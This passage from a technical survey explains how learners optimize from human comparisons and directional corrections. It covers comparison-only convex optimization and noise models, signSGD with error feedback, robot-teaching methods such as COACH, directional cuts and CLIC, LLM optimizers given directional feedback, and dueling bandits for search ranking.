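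The standard fast methods set the length of each step from the length of the gradient, which comparisons don't reveal. Richtárik and Mahran used searches instead. In each round, the learner estimates the downhill direction and searches along it for the lowest point. It also keeps a running sum of all the unit gradient directions so far. It then searches for the lowest point in the plane that passes through the original starting point and contains the new point and the running sum. The next round starts from there.

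The plane search is what makes the method fast. At the lowest point of a plane the gradient is at right angles to it, so each new direction is at right angles to the running sum. After $K$ rounds the sum therefore has length $\sqrt{K}$ and not $K$. Let $\Delta_k$ be the excess loss in round $k$ and $G_k$ the length of the gradient. Convexity and the short running sum give

$$\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{G_k} \le R\sqrt{K}.$$

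The search along the line lowers the loss by at least $G_k^2/2L$ in every round, so the same sum is at least $K^{3/2}\sqrt{\Delta_K}/\sqrt{2L}$. These two facts imply $\Delta_K \le 2LR^2/K^2$, so doubling the number of rounds cuts the guaranteed excess to a quarter. With perfect searches, 15 rounds are enough for $A = 100$. The version that uses only comparisons runs for 100 rounds to allow for its small errors.

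No comparison method can do much better when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$. Any comparison can be answered by looking up two exact losses, so a comparison method can't beat the best function-value method by more than a factor of two. Dorn and colleagues had already proved that function-value methods need on the order of $d\sqrt{A}$ queries in this range. Above $d^2$, cutting planes are the best choice, again up to logarithmic factors. The automated research system LongTails listed a method with nearly the same bound at about the same time.

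This theorem assumes a perfect overseer. At $A = 100$, the plane search must find the minimum to within about $5\times10^{-23}$ times $LR^2$. Ordinary computer arithmetic may not resolve differences that small, and a person is even less likely to. The learner must also know $L$, $R$ and ε in advance. Under these assumptions, the result isolates the effect of losing the sizes, which adds almost no questions.

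### Mistakes that get worse near the optimum

Real overseers make mistakes, and it matters a great deal what kind. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, had in mind people being fitted for glasses or hearing aids who answer "better or worse?". They assumed that an overseer who compares two options whose losses differ by a gap $g$ is right with probability

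$$p(g) \ge \frac{1}{2} + \mu\, g^{\kappa-1}$$

until the advantage over guessing reaches a cap, beyond which it need not grow. The constant μ sets how good the overseer is at telling similar options apart. If κ is 1, reliability has a fixed floor above one half, however similar the two options are. If κ is above 1, reliability fades towards a coin toss as the gap closes. Thurstone's model, with its Gaussian noise, corresponds to κ = 2.

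If reliability is fixed and errors are independent from one repeat to the next, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer, as on the line. Jamieson and colleagues studied strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Their method picks a control at random, searches along it by comparisons, then picks another. After $T$ comparisons with $n$ controls, the excess loss shrinks exponentially, like $e^{-c\sqrt{T/n}}$, and they prove that no method can beat $e^{-cT/n}$. Richtárik and Mahran show that their method also keeps its speed under fixed reliability, with some extra repeats.

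Jamieson and colleagues prove that under fading reliability with κ = 2, the excess loss falls no faster than $\sqrt{n/T}$ in the worst case. Their method achieves $n\sqrt{n/T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the excess loss tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas under fixed reliability it takes only a modest number of extra ones.

To see why, suppose discomfort is the squared distance from the best temperature, and each impression has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer compares some temperature with the best one.

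| Distance from the best | Gap in discomfort | Chance of a right answer | Repeats for a 98% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 1 °C | 1 | 76% | 13 |
| 0.5 °C | 0.25 | 57% | about 210 |
| 0.25 °C | 0.06 | 51.8% | about 3,400 |
| 0.125 °C | 0.02 | 50.4% | about 54,000 |

The bottom of a bowl is nearly flat, so comparisons get harder as the learner nears the minimum. Halving the distance to the minimum divides the gap in value by four. The number of times a question must be repeated grows with one over the square of that gap, so it goes up sixteenfold. Getting within ε of the minimum value means resolving gaps of about ε, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Equivalently, $T$ answers leave an error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$.

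Noisy scores have the same problem, even though they include the sizes that comparisons leave out. For an overseer who reports a number with Gaussian noise instead of a comparison, Jamieson and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that shrinks at the same rate, $\sqrt{n\sigma^2/T}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Their comparison method also works with scores if it uses only which of two scores is larger, and it still matches that rate in $T$. So when scores are noisy, reducing them to comparisons loses little in the long run.

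Noisy gradients allow an error of order $1/T$, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many observations instead of a hundred times as many. In the office, the slope of discomfort is 1 at half a degree from the best temperature and 0.5 at a quarter of a degree. Halving the distance halves the slope but cuts the gap in discomfort to a quarter, so a noisy gradient stays informative closer to the optimum. Near the optimum, an overseer who could roughly report how steeply comfort changes with temperature would be much more useful than one who compares or scores.

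A learner can avoid some of the hardest questions. The method of Jamieson and colleagues compares three equally spaced points on a line. A curve that bends can't have the same height at all three, so if the outer pair or a neighbouring pair ties, some other pair must differ by a measurable amount. If the learner knows that discomfort is symmetric around the best temperature, it can instead compare two points equally far from its current guess. Suppose the guess is 22.1 °C and the best temperature is 22 °C. Discomfort differs by only 0.01 between those two temperatures, but by 0.8 between 20.1 and 24.1 °C, and either comparison shows that the guess is too warm. But if people mind cold more than heat, the wider comparison can wrongly suggest that the guess is too cold.

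Richtárik and Mahran note that Jamieson and colleagues' lower bound for comparisons covers only learners that keep their questions inside a bounded region. In the proof, that region shrinks as the number of questions grows. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ limit therefore doesn't establish how much such tricks can help, and the best possible rate for fading reliability without this restriction is still unknown.

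The number of comparisons rises faster for less favourable losses. In *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) drop the requirement of strong convexity and allow almost any smooth response curve. The number of comparisons their method needs depends on how the overseer's advantage over guessing grows for small gaps in loss between the two options. If the advantage grows in proportion to the gap, as it does for the logistic and Gaussian curves, the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for strongly convex losses and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for losses that are merely convex. If it grows with the cube of the gap, because the overseer hardly notices small differences, the exponents triple to 6 and 12, and in that case the learner should probably settle for a rough answer.

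Even a single gradient estimate now takes many more comparisons. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, study a simple estimator. The learner compares the current point with a point a distance $h$ away in a random direction, gives that direction a plus or minus sign according to the answer, and averages many of these signed directions. If $h$ is small, each answer is nearly a coin toss, so the variance of the average is of order $d^2/(h^2 s)$ after $s$ comparisons. If $h$ is large, the curvature of the loss distorts the answers and adds an error of order $h$. Balancing the two for a target error $\delta$ gives $h$ of order $\delta$ and requires on the order of $d^2/\delta^4$ comparisons, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. If the curvature itself varies smoothly, the number falls to order $d^2/\delta^3$. Both rates are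 optimal, even for a learner that knows the overseer's response curve. Under fixed reliability, only about $d\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons were needed.

Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong show that the estimate from noisy comparisons approaches the gradient times a fixed positive number, so it can be used to compare how steep the loss is at different points. Error-free comparisons of nearby points give only a direction. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, use a similar random-direction scheme on losses that need not be convex, and test it on a standard control problem. Without convexity, the learner is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the lowest point.

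### Routes, networks and preferences without numbers

A delivery company may have to pick the best of a huge number of routes when nobody knows the cost of each road segment and an overseer can only say which of two whole routes is better. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) study problems of this kind, where the cost of an option is the sum of the costs of its parts. They prove that with $n$ possible parts, about $n^2$ error-free comparisons are always enough to find the best option, up to logarithmic factors, whichever combinations are allowed. With 100 segments there could be up to $2^{100}$ combinations, but the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of segments at most.

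Such a small number of questions is enough because the sums being compared are related. If one route beats a second and a third beats a fourth, adding the two inequalities can settle other comparisons without further questions. But for hard problems, working out all these implications may take a computer exponential time, even though few questions are needed.

For several classic problems, Cohen-Addad and colleagues find methods that are also fast. One is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Comparing two trees that differ in a single link shows which of the two links is cheaper, so the learner can sort the links and then build the best tree greedily, with about $n\log n$ comparisons. Another is the minimum cut, the split of a network into two parts that severs the fewest links. Moving one node to the other side and checking whether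 the number of severed links rises or falls shows which side most of the node's links lead to. If all links count equally, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, as does the number of queries in the best-known methods that use the actual counts.

Scheinberg and Xiong show that search by comparison can work even when there is no hidden number for the comparisons to reflect. Any option lies on a surface of options that the overseer finds equally good, and comparisons can reveal the direction perpendicular to that surface. Their method uses this direction in place of the gradient. If the best option is a distance $D$ from the start, the method needs on the order of $dD^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an option that the overseer finds as good as one within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance because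 there is no loss to measure.

The preferences must still be well behaved. The overseer must be able to compare any two options without error, and the preferences must not form cycles, because with a cycle there may be no best option to find. A mixture of two options that are both at least as good as $x$ must also be at least as good as $x$. There must be no broad plateaus of indifference, and the indifference surfaces must curve more tightly nearer the optimum.

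### Each answer has to judge the whole objective

The results for error-free and fixed-reliability comparisons both assume that when the overseer compares two settings, the verdict reflects the whole objective, giving proper weight to every situation in which the settings will be used. In practice, people often judge a single case, such as two search engines on one query or two language models on one prompt.

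Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong give a minimal example in which comparisons on single cases can't reliably show which direction is better on average. Each of two problems has two equally common kinds of case. In the first problem, increasing a parameter raises the loss by 3 in one kind of case and lowers it by 1 in the other, so on average it does harm. In the second, the same change raises the loss by 1 and lowers it by 3, so on average it helps. An overseer who says, without error, whether the change helps in a single case gives the same answers in both problems. Any rule the learner uses to choose a direction will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the problems, however many questions it asks.

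## How far should a learner move when told only the direction?

An overseer who says "warmer" leaves the learner to decide whether to raise the thermostat by a tenth of a degree or five. Richtárik and Mahran's method searches along the direction for the best point, which takes many more questions. A person who corrects a robot while it moves, or an office worker who complains once a day, won't answer that many. The learner then needs another way to choose the step size, or a method that doesn't need one.

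### A fixed step

The simplest solution is to move by the same amount every time. Suppose a room is at 20.2 °C, the best temperature is 22 °C, and every correction moves the thermostat by half a degree. Four corrections take the room to 22.2 °C. The overseer then says "cooler", which takes it back to 21.7 °C, then "warmer", and the room keeps swinging between those two temperatures. A smaller step would narrow the swing, but the room would take longer to get close to 22 °C.

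The best-studied method of this kind is signSGD, which engineers use to train neural networks. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient $g$ of the loss from a small batch of examples and moves the network's parameters $x$ against it. signSGD keeps only the sign of each entry:

$$\text{SGD: } x \leftarrow x - \gamma\, g \qquad\qquad \text{signSGD: } x \leftarrow x - \gamma\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

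The designer chooses the learning rate γ. When many machines train one network together, sending signs instead of full gradients cuts the traffic between them to about one bit per parameter.

With exact gradients, SGD takes smaller steps as it approaches a smooth minimum, because the gradient shrinks. If discomfort is the squared distance from 22 °C, a learning rate of 0.25 halves the distance at every step. The steps of signSGD don't shrink on their own, so the designer has to reduce γ on a schedule. If the steps shrink too fast, the learner may never reach the minimum. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 degrees and so on never add up to more than 2 degrees. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 degrees and so on can cover any distance, but covering 10 degrees takes more than 12,000 steps. If the nth step is 1/√n degrees, 33 steps cover 10 degrees, and the last one is still 0.17 degrees long.

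No step-size schedule helps if the signs are wrong on average. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* with one parameter $x$ between −1 and 1 and a loss of $x/4$, which is lowest at −1. The true gradient is 0.25 everywhere. A quarter of the measured gradients are +4 and the rest are −1, so they average 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which matches the true gradient. But their signs average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With a step size of γ = 0.1, SGD lowers $x$ by 0.025 per step on average, towards the minimum. signSGD raises it by 0.05 per step on average, towards +1, where the loss is highest, and a smaller step slows this drift without reversing it.

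signSGD follows the more common sign, as a majority vote would. If the noise is symmetric around the true gradient, the more common sign is the right one, and earlier work had proved that signSGD converges on smooth losses with Gaussian noise. In the example, a few large gradients outweigh many small ones, and the signs don't show it. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign would help. The average of 100 of them has the right sign about 85% of the time. But someone has to know the sizes to compute that average.

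Signs can also fail without any noise. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the loss

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \epsilon\,|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1,$$

which is lowest at (0, 0). A learner that starts at (1, 1) should lower both parameters together. However, the second term is steeper than the first, so the two entries of the gradient always have opposite signs, and each step raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum of the parameters stays at 2 whatever the step sizes are, and no point with that sum is better than the starting point. The signs have lost part of the direction here as well as the size, because a step with equal changes in every coordinate can only go along a diagonal. A person who nudges a robot arm has more freedom.

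### Carrying over the remainder

Suppose a learner receives corrections of +4, −1, −1 and −1 in turn, and can move only one unit up, one unit down or not at all. If it follows the signs, it moves one step up and three steps down, for a total of −2, although the corrections add up to +1. Karimireddy and colleagues fix this problem in signSGD with error feedback, in which the learner keeps a running total of the difference between the changes it should have made and the steps it took.

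With an account, the learner moves up by 1 after the first correction and carries over the remaining 3. The second correction brings the account to 3 − 1 = 2, so the learner moves up by 1 again and carries over 1. The third brings the account to zero, so the learner doesn't move. The fourth brings it to −1, so the learner moves down by 1 and carries over nothing. The moves add up to +1, as they should.

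The full algorithm also scales the steps. With $d$ parameters and a remainder $e$ that starts at zero, each round computes

$$p = \gamma g + e, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\|p\|_1}{d}\operatorname{sign}(p), \qquad x \leftarrow x - \Delta, \qquad e \leftarrow p - \Delta,$$

where $\|p\|_1/d$ is the average size of the entries of $p$, ignoring their signs. In the office, the gradient of comfort was (3, −0.1) for temperature and fan. A learner that climbs it with γ = 1 first moves by (1.55, −1.55), which changes the fan far too much, and carries over (1.45, 1.45). If the gradient stays the same, the next two steps are (2.9, 2.9) and (3.1, −3.1). Together they make (6, −0.2), which is exactly twice the gradient. The fan changes almost cancel, while the temperature changes add up.

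Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the remainder stays bounded, so the learner uses all the information in the gradients after a delay. For smooth losses, their bound on the squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, as it does for SGD. Compression only adds a term that falls like $1/T$.

They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and repeated each run three times. With 128 pictures per batch, SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients) reached 75.4% accuracy on new pictures. Sign steps scaled to the average size of the gradient were 2.2 percentage points worse, and error feedback was 0.9 points worse. With 8 pictures per batch, which makes the gradients noisier, scaled signs were 36 points worse than SGD with momentum, while error feedback was only 0.6 points worse. They left out unscaled signs because these did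 worse than scaled ones.

A learner whose overseer gives only signs can't use error feedback, which adds the part of the gradient lost in compression to the next step. A machine that compresses its own gradient can calculate both the scale and the remainder because it has the full gradient. An overseer who says only "warmer" gives the learner no magnitude from which to calculate either.

### A step inferred from past corrections

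A series of signs gives some information about distance. If the overseer has said "warmer" five times in a row, the room is probably still well below the best temperature, and if the answers alternate, the room is probably close to it. A learner could lengthen its step by 20% whenever an answer repeats the last one and halve it whenever the answer reverses. Starting at 20.2 °C with a step of half a degree, the learner moves to 20.7, 21.3 and 22.02 °C, then turns back, and reaches 22.002 °C after eight answers.

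If the learner doubled the step after a repeat instead of adding 20%, the room would cycle through 21.7, 23.7, 22.7 and 20.7 °C forever. Unreliable answers can shrink the step before the room reaches the best temperature. If the overseer can't feel the difference within half a degree of the optimum, the answers there are random, and about half of them are reversals, each of which shrinks the step.

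COACH, the robot-teaching framework whose teachers send only signs, infers the step from a model of the teacher. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* sets out the original algorithm. The robot keeps two functions of its current situation: a policy, which chooses the action, and a prediction $H$ of the correction the teacher will give. When a correction $h$ of +1 or −1 arrives, the robot first updates the prediction and then uses its absolute value to scale the change to the policy. For a single situation this amounts to

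$$H \leftarrow H + \beta\,(h - H), \qquad \text{action} \leftarrow \text{action} + |H|\, e\, h,$$

where β sets how fast the prediction changes and $e$ is the largest step, which the designer chooses.

Suppose $e$ is 1 degree, β is 0.3 and the prediction starts at zero. Four corrections of "warmer" raise the prediction to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The steps are the same numbers in degrees, so the room warms from 20 to 22.2 °C. If the corrections then alternate between "cooler" and "warmer", the prediction eventually alternates between about −0.18 and +0.18, and the step falls to about 0.18 degrees. In general, the step falls to $\beta/(2-\beta)$ of the maximum. The temperature still goes up and down, but by less than it would with full steps. Because the functions cover many situations, corrections in one situation also affect the step in similar ones.

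However, $|H|$ measures how consistent the teacher has been, which is an imperfect guide to distance. If the thermostat responds slowly, a teacher may say "warmer" ten times when the room is only 0.1 degrees too cold, and the learner will take the same steps as if the teacher had said it ten times in a room 10 degrees too cold.

In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) replaced the model of the teacher with a memory of past corrections. Their version, D-COACH, turns each correction into a target by shifting the robot's action by a fixed amount, then trains a neural network on a mixture of new and stored targets. In simulated pole-balancing and car-racing tests, the network learned more with a memory when 20% of the corrections were wrong than it did without one when all of them were right.

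Ten people also taught the simulated systems after about five minutes of practice. The systems they taught learned more slowly than those taught by an error-free simulated teacher, but in the pole task they learned much faster than a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the driving task, an experienced teacher took about 75 minutes to produce a policy that averaged 903 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the task.

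When a learner stores targets based on a fixed step size, old targets can become wrong as it improves. Suppose the office is at 20 °C, the overseer says "warmer" and the learner stores a target of 21 °C. Later corrections bring the room to 22 °C, the right temperature, but each time the learner trains on the old target, it moves the room back towards 21 °C. The overseer was right to say "warmer", and only the step size the designer added is wrong. D-COACH limits this problem by keeping only the latest corrections, 200 in the pole task and 1,000 in the driving task.

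### Narrowing down the objective

Jin and colleagues' robot treats a correction as evidence about what the person wants. It rules out every objective that conflicts with the correction and plans a new motion for one of the remaining objectives, so it doesn't have to choose a step size.

An office version has a controller that balances heating costs against cold. It sets the temperature $T$ to minimize

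$$(T - 18)^2 + \theta\,(24 - T)^2,$$

where the first term stands for the cost of heating, the second for discomfort from cold, and the unknown weight θ for how much the overseer cares about being warm. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 4. The controller guesses the middle value, 2, for which the best temperature is 22 °C. The overseer says "cooler". At 22 °C a slightly lower temperature is an improvement only if θ is below 2, so the controller discards the upper half. It now guesses 1, which gives 21 °C, and the overseer says "warmer", so θ lies between 1 and 2. The next guess is 1.5, which gives 21.6 °C. The temperature has moved by 1 degree and then by 0.6, but nobody chose those amounts. They follow from the objective and the range of weights still in play.

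With more weights, the range becomes a region in several dimensions. The robot's cost is a sum of known features of its motion, such as the squared angle of a joint, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Jin and colleagues show that each correction then gives a linear inequality that the true weights must satisfy, and the boundary of that inequality is a cutting plane. The plane always passes through the current guess because the robot's planned motion is already optimal for those weights, so a small change in either direction leaves the cost they assign unchanged to first order.

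A cut near the edge of the region could remove almost nothing. The robot therefore guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With $r$ unknown weights, every cut through that point removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the volume, whatever the direction of the correction. If the weights initially lie within $R$ of zero in each coordinate, the volume shrinks to that of a cube with sides of $2\epsilon$ after at most

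$$K = \frac{r\log(R/\epsilon)}{-\log(1 - 1/r)}$$

corrections. For four weights, a range of 5 and an ε of 0.1, that is 55.

When a method uses the size of a correction, overcorrecting gets easier as the learner nears the optimum. If discomfort is symmetric around 22 °C and the room is at 21.9 °C, an upward correction improves comfort only if it is smaller than 0.2 degrees. At 21.99 °C, it must be smaller than 0.02 degrees. A directional cut uses only the direction, so an upward correction of any size works in both cases.

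Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on the task of swinging up a simulated pendulum. The older method, from research on learning from corrections, constructs the motion the person supposedly intended and shifts the weights towards that motion's features. The program gave both methods corrections with the right sign, and it gave the older method's corrections one of three sizes.

| Size of each correction | Method that uses the size | Method that uses only the direction |
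|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Fast, then a sharp rise in error after about 30 corrections | Learned the true weights |
| 0.001 | Reached the desired motion with different weights | Learned the true weights |
| 0.0008 | Stable but slow | Learned the true weights |

The largest correction size was only 56% above the smallest, yet it made the rival method overshoot near the desired motion. Directional cuts needed fewer corrections at all three sizes. The rival used a fixed learning rate that the experimenters had tuned for best performance. Making a small correction larger has roughly the same effect as raising that rate, so a rate that fell over time might have prevented some of the overshooting. The test shows that this rival is sensitive to correction size, but not that every method using sizes must be.

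They then asked 17 volunteers from an engineering college to teach two simulated robots with a keyboard. One was an arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the other was a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) that had to fly through a gate and land. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was in use. A round counted as a failure if the robot hadn't succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

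| | Arm, direction only | Arm, with size | Quadrotor, direction only | Quadrotor, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 98% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in early failures in the quadrotor game. Ten of the 17 participants said the robot felt much smarter with the directional method. In a later test with a real quadrotor, one novice used three corrections to teach it to fly through a gate.

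The study doesn't show how much of the threefold difference in corrections came from ignoring size, because the two methods also used different update rules. The cutting rule may be more efficient even when the sizes are good. The rival method also read the size from how long the person held down a key, which is an unusual way to express an amount. In the quadrotor game, the rival method needed 12.2 corrections on average when it succeeded, so the limit of 15 left little room for rounds that needed more. A fairer test would give both methods the same weight-update rule and vary only whether it used the sizes.

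A false correction from the overseer can permanently remove the true weights, as a wrong answer does in bisection, unless the method tolerates some false answers. Jin and colleagues average several corrections before each cut, so only the average has to point the right way. That average may still be wrong. It also uses the sizes of the individual corrections if they differ, though with a keyboard every press has the same size.

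The true objective must also be among the candidates. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where it is not, and extends the cuts to safety constraints, such as how close a robot may come to a person. The method assumes that the acceptable constraints fill a region with some volume. If every cut removes at least a fixed share of the candidates and never an acceptable one, only a limited number of corrections is possible. The method therefore either learns an acceptable constraint within a known number of corrections or reports that none of the candidates fits. In tests, which included a real robot arm pouring water, people needed only tens of corrections.

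### A correction as a set of acceptable actions

Planning from an objective requires a model of how the robot moves and a list of relevant features. A neural network that maps camera images directly to actions has neither. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the actions themselves. Its method, CLIC, treats a correction as a set of actions that might be acceptable in that situation.

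In the simplest version, the set contains every action that is closer to the corrected action than to the one the robot took. If the room is at 20 °C, the overseer says "warmer" and the designer assumes a correction of 1 degree, the set contains everything above 20.5 °C. When the room later reaches 22 °C, it is still in the set, so the old correction doesn't pull it back down, whereas a stored target of 21 °C would. Later corrections narrow the range. The designer still has to assume a size for each correction. Too small a size does no harm here, but too large a size can exclude the right answer, as it would if the best temperature were 20.3 °C.

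When an action has many dimensions, half of all possible actions is a very large set, so CLIC usually narrows it to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. The designer chooses its angle according to how accurate the directions are likely to be. In one simulated task with directions that were wrong by 45 degrees, success fell when the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because it could miss the best action. With accurate directions, success fell when the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because it included too many bad actions.

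The network then has to move its actions into the set. The training target multiplies the current policy's probability for each action by a number between 0 and 1 measuring how well the action fits the set. If a policy chose 20, 21 and 22 °C equally often, a sharp boundary at 20.5 °C would give 21 and 22 °C a target probability of one half each. Actions that already fit keep their relative probabilities, so the policy changes no more than the correction requires. Giving every fitting action equal weight, regardless of the current policy, worked much worse.

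Li and colleagues tested CLIC with a scripted teacher whose corrections indicated only a direction. They trained each method for 160 episodes and repeated the experiment three times. D-COACH and the simple version of CLIC both use a policy that has one preferred action in each situation, while the flexible version of CLIC can represent several good actions.

| Success rate with directions only | D-COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
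|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 24% | 7% | 94% |
| Pick up a can | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 12% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | 39% | 65% | 93% |

The first two columns give the fairer comparison of ways to interpret a correction, because their policies are similar. CLIC did better on three tasks and worse on the square nut. Much of the improvement in the last column may come from the more flexible policy, but flexibility alone isn't enough. A diffusion policy, a flexible type of network, succeeded only 1.5% of the time on average when it learned to imitate the stored targets, compared with 96% when the teacher demonstrated the exact action. The flexible version of CLIC succeeded 95% of the time with exact actions and only about two percentage points less often with directions alone.

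Another version of CLIC, which accepts only actions within a small circle around the corrected one, scored 97% with exact actions but zero with directions, because the circle was too small to contain the best action. Whether a correction helps can therefore depend on how wide a range of actions the learner accepts in response.

People may also want to switch between giving amounts and giving directions. In one experiment, a person taught a real robot arm to pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl and could choose either kind of correction. The teacher took over and showed the robot exact movements for roughly the first 16 episodes, because its policy was still poor. After that, the teacher made small adjustments with directions, and the success rate rose from 60% in episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. With only one such task, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the switch. The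 order makes sense, though, because a large change takes many small directional steps and a small change is easy to overshoot.

### Directions in words

Most people say which way to change something and expect the listener to judge how much. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says that a coffee is too hot, which is directional feedback. Saying that the temperature isn't quite right is non-directional feedback, which identifies what to change but not which way, while a score alone identifies neither.

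In 2023, Nie and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. The models had to find the lowest point of four standard mathematical functions with two inputs. They had ten guesses, and in each round they saw their earlier guesses and the resulting values. Over ten trials per condition, both models did better with feedback than with values alone, and their final guesses were about as good as those of SGD with a tuned learning rate. GPT-4 made better use of limited feedback, but its final guesses were further from the optimum than those of GPT-3.5. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may be because each model chose its own step size and had only ten steps.

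Given a second prompt, the model used its past guesses and scores to generate a direction for changing the input, without help from an overseer. This was less useful than directional feedback from outside but better than none.

Nie and colleagues then had one model write instructions for another, which composed poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables per line. A program counted the syllables and reported whether each line needed more or fewer. The optimizer kept new instructions only if they raised the share of correct lines, so a change that was too large or in the wrong direction couldn't make the stored instructions worse by that measure. Scores reliably improved on all four tasks.

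Neither experiment tested a direction on its own. In the mathematical test, the directional feedback was the derivative, which includes the steepness as well as the sign. In the poetry test, the program reported the number of syllables in each line, and the model also had the required number. If a line had nine syllables and needed seven, the model could calculate that it should remove two. In a closer test of the coffee drinker's kind of feedback, the program would report only that the line is too long.

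## How costly is it to learn by comparing options while using them?

When a search engine compares two ranking programs on live users, every comparison gives some users worse results than they could have had. The number of comparisons doesn't measure this loss, because comparing two terrible programs counts the same as comparing two good ones.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted search engines to learn from their users' clicks. Hired judges are expensive and don't know who is searching, and raw click counts are misleading because people tend to click on higher results whatever their relevance. Clicks are more reliable when two rankings are interleaved on one page, but they show only which ranking is better. Yue and Joachims named this problem after the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler tries to find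 the best of several slot machines while playing them. The gambler sees a payout after every pull, whereas the learner in a dueling bandit picks two options each round and sees only which one wins.

Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, give the example of a company that installs a search system for a new customer and must choose among $K$ built-in ranking programs. Let $\epsilon(x, y)$ be the margin by which $x$ beats $y$, meaning its win rate minus one half. If $b^*$ is the best program and the learner shows $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

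$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\epsilon(b^*, x_t) + \epsilon(b^*, y_t)\big].$$

If the best program would beat $x$ 61% of the time, each showing of $x$ adds 0.11 to the regret. Both programs in a comparison count because the user sees a mixture of their results. A weaker version of regret counts only the better of the two. Comparing the best program with itself adds no regret, but the winner is then random, so the learner gains no information.

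### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works as follows:

1. Pick one program at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining program in turn, over and over, and keep a tally for each pair.
3. Drop any program that the candidate has clearly beaten.
4. When some program has clearly beaten the candidate, drop the candidate and put the winner in its place. Also drop every program that is behind the old candidate at that moment, even if only slightly. Then start new tallies.
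5. When one program is left, show it to everyone from then on.

"Clearly" means that the share of wins in $n$ comparisons differs from one half by more than $\sqrt{\ln(TK^2)/n}$.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) reprints win rates for six programs, estimated from a working search engine. Program A beats B and C 55% of the time, D 54%, and E and F 61%. Suppose the engine expects a million users, the first candidate is E, and every tally matches its expected value. After about 1,440 comparisons, A clearly beats E. F, which beats E only 49% of the time, is behind E by then and is also eliminated. Eliminating B and C then takes about 7,000 comparisons with A each, and eliminating D takes about 10,900. The search uses about 32,000 users and has a regret of about 2,300, compared with 120,000 for showing random pairs to all million users.

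In the second round, D adds more regret than B or C because it is closer to A. Detecting a margin of ε takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, and each adds about ε to the regret, so the total grows as $1/\epsilon$. Yue and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order $(K/\epsilon)\log T$, where ε is the margin between the two best programs, and that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly.

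An ordinary knockout tournament can do far worse. Suppose two programs lose to the best one almost every time, but one of them beats the other 51% of the time. Under the same stopping rule, a match between either of them and the best program would take about 70 comparisons, but a match between the two would take about 174,000, each adding nearly the maximum regret.

The guarantee assumes that the programs have a fixed order and that margins grow with distance in that order. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, X must beat Z by at least the larger of the two margins and at most their sum. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this, but the search engine's figures don't. C beats D 54% of the time and D beats E equally often, but C beats E only 51% of the time. Some of this discrepancy may be estimation error.

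### When comparisons cost no more than scores

Ailon and colleagues found a way to reuse algorithms built for numerical rewards. They assume that every option has an average value between 0 and 1, and that the chance of choosing $y$ over $x$ is

$$P(y \text{ over } x) = \frac{1 + v_y - v_x}{2}.$$

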